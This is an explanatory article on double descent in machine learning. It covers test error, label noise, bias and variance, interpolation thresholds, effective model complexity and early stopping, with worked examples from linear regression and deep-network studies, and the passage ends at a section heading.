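# Double descent and whether networks learn useful features after overfitting

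## Training, test error and what overfitting means

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine-learning model's error changes on data outside its training set. As a neural network gets larger or trains for longer, this error can fall, rise, then fall again. Statisticians knew about the first fall and the rise long before the second fall drew attention. They explained the rise by saying that, past a certain point, the model fits accidents of its training examples instead of patterns that hold elsewhere. That explanation makes the second fall surprising and raises the question of what the network was learning while its error rose.

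### Learning from labelled photographs

A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs receives each photograph as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, describes the task as finding a good map from those 30,000 numbers to a single one, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. Suppose someone labels 1,000 such photographs to train the program, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels in a training set are called label noise. Most real collections contain some by accident, and researchers often add more on purpose so that they know exactly which examples a network should not fit.

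A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, arranged in layers. The photograph goes in at one end, and at the other end comes a probability that it shows a cat. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the network's probabilities match the labels. The usual method is gradient descent:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

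Here $w_t$ is the set of all the weights after step $t$, $L$ is the loss, and the gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Each step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. In practice, each step usually uses a small batch of photographs. One pass through all 1,000 photographs is called an epoch, and with batches of 50 it takes 20 steps. Training often runs for hundreds of epochs, so the network trains on the same 100 wrong labels hundreds of times.

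A program that stored the 1,000 photographs with their labels would label all of them correctly but might be useless on new ones. Networks are therefore judged by their test error, the share of wrong answers on photographs that played no part in training. Hanada warns against the common mistake of trying several designs and keeping the one with the best test score. This fits the choice to the test set, which then no longer shows how well the chosen design does on new data. To avoid this, people can compare designs on a third collection, the validation set, and leave the test set untouched until the end. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing as a common split, so 1,000 training photographs would go with about 333 in each of the other two sets. We assume that all the labels in those two sets are correct,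 so that test error measures how well the network tells cats from dogs, not how well it agrees with a careless labeller.

### Why loss can rise while error falls

Error counts wrong answers, while loss also depends on how confident each answer was. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for one photograph is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. As *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out, cross-entropy grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one.

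For example, a network might be tested on ten photographs. Early in training it gets seven right, with $p = 0.7$ for the correct label on each, and three wrong, with $p = 0.4$. Its error is 30% and its average loss is 0.52. Later it gets eight right, with $p = 0.99$, and two wrong, with $p = 0.01$. The error drops to 20%, but the average loss rises to 0.93, nearly all of it from the two mistakes.

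In real networks, validation loss can also rise while validation error falls. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, for 4,000 epochs. Between epoch 50 and the end, the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They explain this with a simpler model, a linear classifier whose training examples a straight boundary can separate perfectly. Once the classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent can still lower the training loss by scaling up the weights, which makes every answer more confident. The weights then grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, and so does the loss on any validation example that stays on the wrong side of the boundary. Meanwhile, the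 boundary may still be improving. The proof doesn't cover a deep network with all its layers training at once, but in the CIFAR-10 run the overall size of the last layer's weights doubled between epoch 50 and the end.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues also found that a 110-layer network's test error on the 100-class version of the collection fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), another network's loss on misclassified test images rose sharply after epoch 150.

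In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) divide the loss into calibration error, which is general over- or underconfidence, and refinement error, which reflects how well the network can tell the classes apart. They find that the two reach their lowest points at different epochs. A common way to correct calibration is to rescale the network's confidence by a single number after training, which changes none of its answers. A rising test loss may therefore come largely from calibration error that this rescaling can correct. This makes it weak evidence that a network has stopped learning anything useful, and a rise in test error is much better evidence.

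### Overfitting, bias and variance

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) defines overfitting by comparing two classifiers. A classifier $h$ has error $\hat{R}(h)$ on its training set and expected error $R(h)$ on new data. It has overfitted if some other classifier $h'$ has higher training error, $\hat{R}(h') > \hat{R}(h)$, but lower expected error on new data, $R(h') < R(h)$. The other classifier can be the same network at an earlier epoch. The overfitting phase is the part of training in which training error falls while test error rises.

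Label noise shows how this can happen. A network that had learned only to tell cats from dogs, and did so perfectly, would have a training error of 10%, because its answers would differ from the 100 wrong labels. Gradient descent reduces the loss on wrong labels as well as right ones, and the training error can reach zero only if the network answers "dog" for particular photographs of cats. Fitting every training example, including those with wrong labels, is called interpolation. It can cause errors on new photographs, since a cat that resembles one of the mislabelled cats may now be classified as a dog. Overfitting can also happen without wrong labels. If most of the dogs in the 1,000 photographs happened to be lying on grass, a network could fit that coincidence too.

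The classical theory explains overfitting through two quantities, bias and variance. Imagine collecting not one set of 1,000 photographs but many, and training a fresh network on each. Then show all the networks the same new photograph $x$, for which the correct output is $f(x)$. If $h_S(x)$ is the output of the network trained on set $S$, and $\mathbb{E}_S$ means the average over all the sets, then

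$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_S[h_S(x)] - f(x), \qquad \text{variance} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[(h_S(x) - \mathbb{E}_S[h_S(x)])^2\big].$$

Bias is how far the networks' average prediction is from the true value. Variance is how much their predictions differ because they were trained on different data. For squared error, the expected error on new data equals the squared bias plus the variance plus a term for noise in the new data's labels, which no model can remove.

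Made-up outputs show how reducing one of the two can increase the other. The new photograph shows a cat, so the correct output is 1. Five networks of each kind have trained on five different sets.

| Kind of network | Outputs | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, rigid | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.004 | 0.164 |
| Larger, flexible | 1.0, 1.0, 0.1, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.144 | 0.234 |

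The flexible networks' average prediction is closer to the truth, and three of the five are exactly right. But one is far off because of something in its own training set, perhaps a mislabelled photograph similar to this one, so their total error is higher.

In the classical view, test error follows a U shape as a model becomes more flexible. A very simple model cannot represent the difference between cats and dogs, so it has high bias and does badly on both training and test data, which is called underfitting. Adding flexibility at first reduces bias quickly and adds little variance, so test error falls. Later there is hardly any bias left to remove, but variance keeps growing, so test error rises. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* gives a worked example of fitting polynomial curves to data points, in which orders 1 and 2 underfit, order 5 gives the lowest test error, and higher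 orders overfit. Training for longer has a similar effect to using a larger model, since more steps let the weights move further and fit finer detail.

A second argument for the U comes from bounds on how far test error can exceed training error. For a model that chooses among a finite number $|\mathcal{H}|$ of possible classifiers, using $m$ training examples, Neal quotes the standard result that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

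$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

This assumes that the new photographs come from the same source as the training set and are labelled in the same way. With 1,000 photographs, a million possible classifiers and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 0.09, so the error on new data is at most about nine percentage points above the training error. A modest network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent as many as $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ classifiers, which raises the last term to about 105. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound no longer rules anything out. As Neal notes, an upper bound of this kind does not show that large networks will do badly, though people often read it that way.

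The bias-variance argument has a similar gap. The formula expresses error as a sum, but it doesn't prove that one part must grow when the other shrinks. Neal traces the idea of a trade-off to 1952 and its popularity in machine learning to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues, who wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Their experiments with two simpler methods gave clear U-shaped curves. In their neural networks, variance fell again at the larger sizes, which they attributed to training problems. Later measurements suggest that the drop was real. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that bias falls steadily as networks get wider, while variance first rises and then falls.

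Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a leading textbook's rule that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". They contrast this rule with the large networks that, in practice, routinely fit their training data exactly and still perform well on new data, in some cases despite considerable label noise. Zero training error alone therefore doesn't prove that a model is bad. The U-shaped curve still describes test error well for polynomials and many other classical methods, and it describes the first part of the test error curve for many neural networks.

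### Early stopping

If test error falls and then rises during training, early stopping uses the validation set to choose a model from near the lowest point. After each epoch, the program measures the error on the 333 validation photographs and saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Training ends when the validation error has clearly begun to rise, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation error becomes the finished model. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) lists early stopping among the standard guards against overfitting and calls the turn from falling to rising test loss the "classic sign" of overfitting.

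The choice between loss and error also affects when to stop training. Berta and colleagues find that stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise that is best for neither confidence nor the ability to separate classes, because the two peak at different epochs. Soudry and colleagues advise watching the validation error instead. In their CIFAR-10 run, stopping at the lowest loss they list would have kept the network from epoch 50 and given up 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

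Early stopping also assumes that a network learns general patterns before it fits accidental ones. If the network learns useful patterns and wrong labels at the same time, stopping when test error is lowest to avoid fitting the wrong labels means missing some of the useful patterns.

### Features and the layer that reads them

A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and uses to predict. In the cat-and-dog network one feature might respond to pointed ears and another to a patch of grass, though many have no such tidy description. Nobody programs these in. Hanada treats all the layers before the last as a single function $\phi$ that turns a photograph $x$ into a list of feature values $\phi(x)$, while the last layer only weighs them up. With two classes the network's score for "cat" is

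$$z = u \cdot \phi(x),$$

where $u$ holds the weights of the final layer: a large positive number for a feature that counts towards "cat", a negative one for a feature that counts towards "dog". The two parts are separable in practice. Hanada's example is a network that has learned to recognise handwritten English letters. Its features probably suit German handwriting too, so one can keep $\phi$ and replace only the last step.

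Test error depends on both the features $\phi$ and the final-layer weights $u$. A network might compute an excellent feature for ear shape but have high test error because its final layer, fitted to 100 wrong labels, gives that feature too little weight. Test error could also improve without any new features forming, if the final layer learned to use the existing ones better.

Test error can rise even while some answers improve. Suppose that between epoch 30 and epoch 100 the test error of the cat-and-dog network goes from 12% to 18%, or from 40 wrong answers to 60. Perhaps 20 photographs went from right to wrong and nothing else changed. It is just as possible that 30 went from right to wrong while 10 others went from wrong to right. Those 10 might be luck, or they might be the first effect of a feature that the network did not have at epoch 30. The test error curve looks the same in each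 case, so we cannot tell from it whether the network is only memorising once test error has begun to rise, or also learning something that holds for new data.

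## The double-descent curve in model size and training time

The rise in test error that classical theory predicts is often temporary. Past a certain model size, test error begins to fall again, which researchers call the second descent. Double descent is model-wise if it appears as model size grows, and epoch-wise if it appears as a single network trains for longer. The peak between the two falls lies close to the interpolation threshold, the model size or training time at which the network can barely fit its training set. Hardly anyone disputes that the curve exists, but people disagree about what causes the second descent in deep networks.

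### Early observations

In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), Loog, Viering and colleagues trace the curve back to 1989, when Vallet and two colleagues trained linear classifiers on artificial data. They plotted error against the number of training examples instead of model size. For these classifiers, the peak depends on the ratio of the two, so it appears on either axis. In *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (1989), the same three researchers linked the overfitting to the spread of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which reflects how unevenly the training examples cover the directions of the input space.

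Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, solved a similar model exactly. A linear network with $N$ inputs learns to imitate another linear network from $\alpha N$ examples. Its behaviour changes abruptly at $\alpha = 1$, where there are as many examples as inputs. Just above that point, noise in the training data adds error proportional to $1/(\sqrt{\alpha}-1)$, which grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Training also becomes extremely slow there. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that in certain very large models of this kind, performance improves as soon as $\alpha$ moves away from 1.

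In 1998 Skurichina and Duin found that a classifier at the peak of the error curve could improve when given extra features made of random numbers. Two years later Duin plotted error against the number of features on real data and got curves much like modern double-descent curves. Belkin and colleagues, who gave double descent its name, later wrote that it "may have been historically overlooked", which Loog and colleagues disputed in a letter to the journal.

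The double-descent curve was easy to miss. Belkin and colleagues point out that classical statistics mostly used a small, fixed set of features, so nobody varied the model size enough to see the whole curve. The peak is also narrow, and early stopping or a penalty on large weights can hide it.

### Networks that fit random labels

Interest in the question revived after *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained ordinary image networks on the result without changing any settings. One network, with about 1.6 million weights, fitted all the random labels. It classified 9.78% of test images correctly, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

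With the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image, but it got 85.75% of the test images right. It was trained without altered copies of the images or a penalty on large weights, two common guards against overfitting. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, the network still fitted the whole training set, and test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. So a network of fixed size with zero training error can have a test error anywhere from about 14% to 90%. Bounds that depend only on which labellings a network can fit are the same in all these cases, so they can't explain the difference.

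The experiments with partly random labels also showed that a network can fit wrong labels and still keep some of what it learned from the correct ones. Belkin and colleagues set out to measure how test error depends on network size, which those experiments did not show.

Their first model was a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. In the notation of the previous section, the features $\phi$ are random and fixed, and training fits only the final weights $u$. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. As they added features, test error followed the classical U and then rose sharply. At 10,000 features, one for each training image, the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, test error fell quickly, eventually below the lowest point of the U.

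Ordinary two-layer networks, in which training adjusts both layers, gave a similar curve. With 4,000 training images and ten output classes, the threshold came at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 units in the hidden layer. Small networks often get stuck during training, so Belkin and colleagues started each network below the threshold from the weights of a smaller trained network. When they started every network from random weights, the results varied much more from run to run, but the two descents were still visible.

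They found the same shape with random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees. The horizontal axis first shows the number of leaves on each tree, then switches to the number of trees once the trees fit the training data. The second descent comes from averaging more trees, which is different from making one model bigger.

### Where the peak comes from in linear regression

In linear regression it is possible to calculate the peak exactly. Suppose each example is a list $x$ of $p$ features, all independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This input distribution is called isotropic Gaussian because it has the same spread in every direction. The label is

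$$y = x\cdot\beta + \varepsilon,$$

where $\beta$ holds the true weights and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. We have $n$ examples, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, and we want an estimate $\hat\beta$ of the weights. The error in this setting is the average squared difference between prediction and label, not a share of wrong answers. Since the features are independent with variance 1, a wrong estimate adds $\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2$ to the error on new data.

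With fewer features than examples, no choice of weights fits all the noisy labels, and least squares picks the weights with the smallest training error:

$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y = \beta + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \varepsilon.$$

The second term is the error caused by noise. Its average squared length is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the diagonal entries of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. The $j$th diagonal entry is 1 divided by the squared length of what remains of column $j$ of $X$ after subtracting its projection onto the span of the other $p-1$ columns. This remainder lies in a space of $n-p+1$ dimensions, and its squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-p+1$ degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of that squared length averages $1/(n-p-1)$. There are $p$ diagonal entries, so the variance is $\sigma^2 p/(n-p-1)$.

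As $p$ approaches $n$, the other columns can reproduce nearly all of feature $j$. The fitted weight on feature $j$ then depends on the small remainder, so a little noise in the labels changes that weight a great deal.

With more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit every label exactly. Minimum-norm least squares picks the shortest one, $\hat\beta = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$. Gradient descent from zero finds the same solution, as Lafon and Thomas (2024), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, prove for a small enough learning rate. Every step adds some combination of the training examples to the weights, so the weights never leave the space that those examples span, and that space contains only one exact solution, the shortest. The calculation of the noise term is then the same as before with $n$ and $p$ swapped:

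$$\text{variance from label noise} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p-1} & \text{if } p \le n-2,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\sigma^2 n}{p-n-1} & \text{if } p \ge n+2.\end{cases}$$

Breiman and Freedman derived the first line in 1983. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, added the second and proved both for any finite number of examples and features. By now the result is standard: *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) presents a version of it as a well-known theorem. With 100 examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formulas give:

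| Number of features $p$ | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from label noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Share of the signal missed, on average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

For 99, 100 or 101 features, the expected error is infinite. Any single fit has a finite error, but the remainder is occasionally so close to zero that the average error over many fits does not converge.

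At exactly 100 features, only one weight vector fits all 100 labels, and it usually needs very large weights to match the noise. With 1,000 features, many weight vectors fit the labels exactly. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that variance falls because the solution can spread the fit to the same labels over more features, which makes the weights smaller. A well-tuned penalty on large weights has a similar effect and removes the peak.

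### What happens to bias

The last row of the table shows the bias that comes from having so many features. Below the threshold, the estimate has no bias, because the model includes every feature that matters. Above it, the 100 examples determine the weights along only 100 of the $p$ possible directions, and the minimum-norm solution is zero in all the others. On average, it therefore misses a fraction $1-n/p$ of $\|\beta\|^2$.

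Hastie and colleagues count all of this as squared bias, because they treat the training inputs as fixed. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, lets the inputs vary between training sets, as our definition of bias and variance does. The total is the same, but the squared bias is then only $(1-n/p)^2\|\beta\|^2$, and the rest is variance, because different training sets cover different directions.

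In this simplest case, the second descent achieves little. If $\|\beta\|^2 = 1$, the two rows add up to about 1.0 at 1,000 features, which is the error from predicting zero every time. But the comparison is a little artificial, because each new feature also adds to the true function the model has to learn.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu study a more natural case. The truth depends on a fixed set of 100 features, and the model sees only $p$ of them. The features it doesn't see act as extra noise, so adding features now reduces one source of error. They use 40 examples, $\|\beta\|^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, and compare adding the features in random order with adding the most important ones first. For the second order, the squared weight of the $j$th feature is proportional to $1/j^2$. Their formulas give these expected errors:

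| Features used | 0 | 14 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.72 | 26 | 25 | 1.57 | 0.67 |
| Most important first | 1.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

When features are added in random order, the best model uses all 100, far past the threshold. If someone knows which features matter, the best model uses only about 14, and no model past the threshold has nearly as low an error. So the second descent can end at a much higher error than the lowest point of the first. Hastie and colleagues describe a case more favourable to large models, where the features are many noisy measurements of a few underlying quantities. Each new feature then adds some information about those quantities, so error can keep falling as the model grows.

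In these linear models, the features are given, and training only decides how much weight each one gets. A second descent in test error is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a model has learned new features.

### Deep networks of different sizes

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the curve in the kinds of network that people used in practice. In their main experiments, they trained ResNet18s, which are 18-layer image networks, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, the version with 100 classes. They varied the width of the layers from very narrow to the standard size and trained every network for 4,000 epochs with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. This is far longer than in most other work, because they wanted each network to fit as much of its training set as it could.

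Before training, they replaced between 0 and 20% of the labels with wrong ones, chosen at random once and kept fixed. In nearly all their plots, they measured test error against the correct labels. They also trained simpler five-layer image networks, and trained Transformers, the design behind modern language models, to translate German into English and English into French.

On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the test error of the ResNets flattened out near the interpolation threshold and then continued to fall. With added label noise, the flat part became a peak, and more noise made it higher. The peak also moved towards larger networks, because a noisier training set takes a larger network to fit. Adding more images and showing the network shifted and mirrored copies of the images also make the training set harder to fit, and both moved the peak in the same direction. Because the peak moved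 with the threshold, its position near the threshold is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Several settings had a peak with no added noise. The translation Transformers had one, as did the ResNets and five-layer networks on CIFAR-100. Five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 had one when trained with Adam, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. The translation results need some caution because they measure test loss, which can rise just because a network is too confident. The training method discouraged extreme confidence, which makes this less of a worry. The CIFAR-100 results don't have this problem because they measure the share of wrong answers directly.

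Nakkiran and colleagues think double descent depends on a mismatch between the labels and what the network can easily represent. Random labels are a convenient way to create this mismatch, but not essential. They imagine wrong labels that follow a fixed rule far too complicated for the network to find. A perfect classifier could still get every label right, so there would technically be no noise, yet the network would behave exactly as if the labels were random. This is a thought experiment, but it fits the peaks on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

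Their explanation for the peak resembles the one for linear regression. At the threshold, effectively only one network fits the training set, and forcing it to fit even a few wrong labels ruins its answers on other images. Larger networks can fit the data in many ways, some of which also work well on new images. To test how sensitive the networks were to noise, the researchers trained groups of five on differently corrupted labels and combined each group's predictions by vote. Voting helped most near the threshold. Since averaging reduces variance but has little effect on bias, this suggests that variance causes much of the peak in deep networks too.

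The work does not explain why training finds one of the good fits. OpenAI, where some of the research took place, writes in its summary that gradient descent leads to good models "for reasons we don't yet understand".

### Effective model complexity

In the linear model the peak comes where features and examples are equal in number. For deep networks, counting weights doesn't work so well. Label noise moves the peak even though it changes neither the number of weights nor the number of images. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define complexity by what a training procedure can fit. A training procedure $\mathcal{T}$ includes the network's design and size, the optimiser and the length of training. Its effective model complexity is the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error of about zero:

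$$\mathrm{EMC}_{\mathcal{D},\epsilon}(\mathcal{T}) = \max\{n : \mathbb{E}_{S\sim\mathcal{D}^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(\mathcal{T}(S))] \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution, $S$ is a training set of $n$ examples drawn from it, $\mathrm{Error}_S$ is the error on $S$, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. A narrow ResNet that could fit up to 30,000 CIFAR-10 images in 4,000 epochs would have an effective model complexity of 30,000. Training it for only 100 epochs or adding wrong labels would lower that number.

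Their hypothesis is about how this number compares with the actual size $n$ of the training set:

- **Under-parameterised:** the effective complexity is well below $n$, and any change that raises it lowers test error.
- **Critically parameterised:** the effective complexity is close to $n$, and raising it may lower test error or increase it.
- **Over-parameterised:** the effective complexity is well above $n$, and raising it lowers test error again.

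The narrow ResNet in the example would be under-parameterised with 50,000 training images but over-parameterised with 5,000.

The definition explains why label noise, training time and the amount of data can all move the peak, but its predictions are rather loose. Nakkiran and colleagues say they have no principled way to choose $\epsilon$ and no formal meaning for "well below" or "well above". In the critical range, where the peak occurs, the hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall, and nobody can predict how wide that range will be.

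With their usual choice of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the share of wrong labels a network must fit to reach the threshold depends on how noisy the data is. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the network must fit at least half of the wrong ones to get its training error down to 10%. If only 5% are wrong, it can get there without fitting any of them.

### When more data makes things worse

If the peak comes where the model can only just fit its training set, adding training examples can push a large model towards it. Nakkiran works through this for linear regression with 1,000 features, $\|\beta\| = 1$ and noise of variance 0.01. The error beyond the unavoidable noise is the missed signal plus the variance given above. It falls from about 0.51 with 500 examples to 0.19 with 900, then rises to about 1.1 with 990, nearly six times the error with 900. Past 1,000 examples it falls again, to 0.10 at 1,100.

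The extra examples give more information about the true weights, but each new one lies almost entirely in directions that the earlier ones already cover. To fit its noisy label exactly while still fitting the others, the regression can only use the small part of the example that lies outside those directions, and this takes a very large change in the weights.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the same thing in translation when they trained Transformers of various sizes on 4,000 and on 18,000 examples. The larger training set lowered the test loss curve overall but also moved its peak towards larger models. For some intermediate sizes the second effect was stronger, so 4.5 times as much data gave a worse test loss. On CIFAR-10 the two effects roughly cancelled for some five-layer networks, and four times as many images did not improve test error.

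Nakkiran and colleagues saw no case in which more data worsened test performance when every network was stopped at its best epoch, but they knew of no reason why it could not happen. Early stopping also removed most of the peaks in test error as model size increased, though the peak remained for ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels.

### Training for longer

Longer training raises effective model complexity, so a single network might pass through all three ranges as it trains. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with ResNet18s of three sizes on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. The smallest network could never fit the training set, and its test error kept falling throughout training. The medium-sized network could only just fit the training set by the end. Its test error followed the classical U, so stopping early would have given a lower test error. The largest network's test error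 fell, rose as the network came close to fitting all the labels, and then fell again.

The large network showed a second descent in every repeat of the experiment, which covered three optimisers and three learning-rate schedules. When a change in settings made the network fit its training set earlier or later, the peak shifted in the same direction.

The amount of label noise did make a difference, and more so than for model size:

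| Data and network | Added label noise | Double descent in model size | Double descent in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network (plain gradient descent) | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network (plain gradient descent) | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
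| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, five-layer network | none | yes | no |
| Translation, Transformer | none | yes | no |

Epoch-wise double descent did not appear in any setting tested for it without added label noise, even where test error peaked as model size increased. These experiments show that it happens reliably when many labels are wrong, but they give little reason to expect it in an ordinary training run on mostly correct labels.

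Effective model complexity is also a better guide to when the second fall begins than to what the network is learning during it. The same curve could come from a better way of fitting the wrong labels, for example, or from useful features that training fits only slowly.

If training stops when validation error starts to rise, the network will never reach a second descent, which sometimes takes the error lower than the first. Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on data with 10% label noise and found some whose test error at the end of training was below its earlier minimum.

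## The view that training should stop before the noise is fitted

Early stopping is based on the assumption that a network learns general patterns before it fits wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, describe this order as the usual picture of training on noisy data. If networks do learn in this order, a network in the overfitting phase mostly learns errors, and the best checkpoint comes from just before that phase begins.

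### Which labels networks fit first

Much of the early evidence comes from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, by Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017). They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on validation images peaked before accuracy on the training set was high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. They also counted the validation images for which a tiny change to the pixels could change the network's answer. That count rose greatly as the network began to fit the noise, which means its class boundaries ran close to many more of these images.

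In another experiment, they trained a small network for one epoch 100 times, each time from different random starting weights. With real data, it got many of the same examples right every time. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Their explanation is that real examples share patterns, so a network that picks up a common pattern gets many examples right at once.

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) randomised up to half the labels of 50,000 MNIST images and trained networks on them. When training stopped early, the network predicted the true label for nearly every training image, even where the label it had trained on was wrong. After 200 epochs, the same kind of network had fitted nearly all the wrong labels and did much worse on test images.

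Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, saw the same order in a VGG network, an older standard design for images. They trained it on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the flipped labels first fell, because it was learning the true ones, and then rose to 100%.

Networks don't always fit the right answers first. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 (the remainder when a sum is divided by 113), with some wrong answers in the training set. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones. This happened with several optimisers, whether or not the network could fit the whole training set.

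Modular addition is an unusual task, since neighbouring inputs have different answers and a new network has no simple pattern to pick up. But Liu and Lu saw the same early order in a three-layer network on MNIST, where simple patterns do exist. They used the whole training set for every step, and suggest that a wrong label can then affect the weights more than a right one. So whether a network fits clean labels first seems to depend on both the data and the training method.

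### Why gradient descent fits strong directions first

The usual order has a simple explanation in linear regression. A data direction is a combination of the input features, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how much the training examples vary along it. Let $\hat w$ be the weight along one such direction that best fits the training labels, noise included. For squared error, the gradient along that direction is $\lambda(w_t-\hat w)$, so each step of gradient descent gives

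$$w_{t+1}-\hat w = (1-\eta\lambda)(w_t-\hat w).$$

The distance to $\hat w$ shrinks by the same factor at every step. Starting from zero, the weight after $t$ steps is

$$w_t = \big[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t\big]\,\hat w,$$

and the part in square brackets is the fitted share. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, use an example with one strong direction, where $\eta\lambda = 0.05$, and one weak direction, where $\eta\lambda = 0.001125$. Gradient descent fits half of the strong direction in 14 steps and half of the weak one in 616.

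To see what this does to the error on new data, let $A$ be the error from ignoring a direction completely, and $B$ the error that label noise adds once training has fitted the direction completely. With a share $s$ fitted, the direction contributes about

$$A(1-s)^2 + Bs^2,$$

which is lowest at $s = A/(A+B)$. Suppose that $A$ is 1 for the strong direction and only 0.01 for the weak one, while $B$ is 0.05 for both. Ideally, training would fit 95% of the strong direction and 17% of the weak one.

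| Steps | 0 | 10 | 60 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of strong direction fitted | 0 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of weak direction fitted | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Error on new data | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.100 |

Stopping after about 60 steps gives an error only slightly more than half the error at the end of training. Early stopping acts as a filter that passes strong directions and suppresses weak ones, and it doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong.

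The filter only helps if the weak directions contain mostly noise. If $A$ were 1 for the weak direction too, stopping at 60 steps would leave an error of 0.92, while waiting for about 2,700 steps would reduce it to 0.10. Gradient descent fits directions faster when the data varies more along them, whether or not they are useful.

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes earlier work on deep linear networks, which have several layers but can only compute linear functions. These networks also learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and memorise noise late in training.

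For ordinary networks, Li and colleagues use the Jacobian, a table of how much each training prediction changes when each weight changes slightly. Its singular values play the role of the eigenvalues above. In a network with about 270,000 weights and 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 singular values were more than a tenth of the largest. Random wrong labels would therefore lie mostly outside the few strong directions.

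### Proofs that favour early stopping

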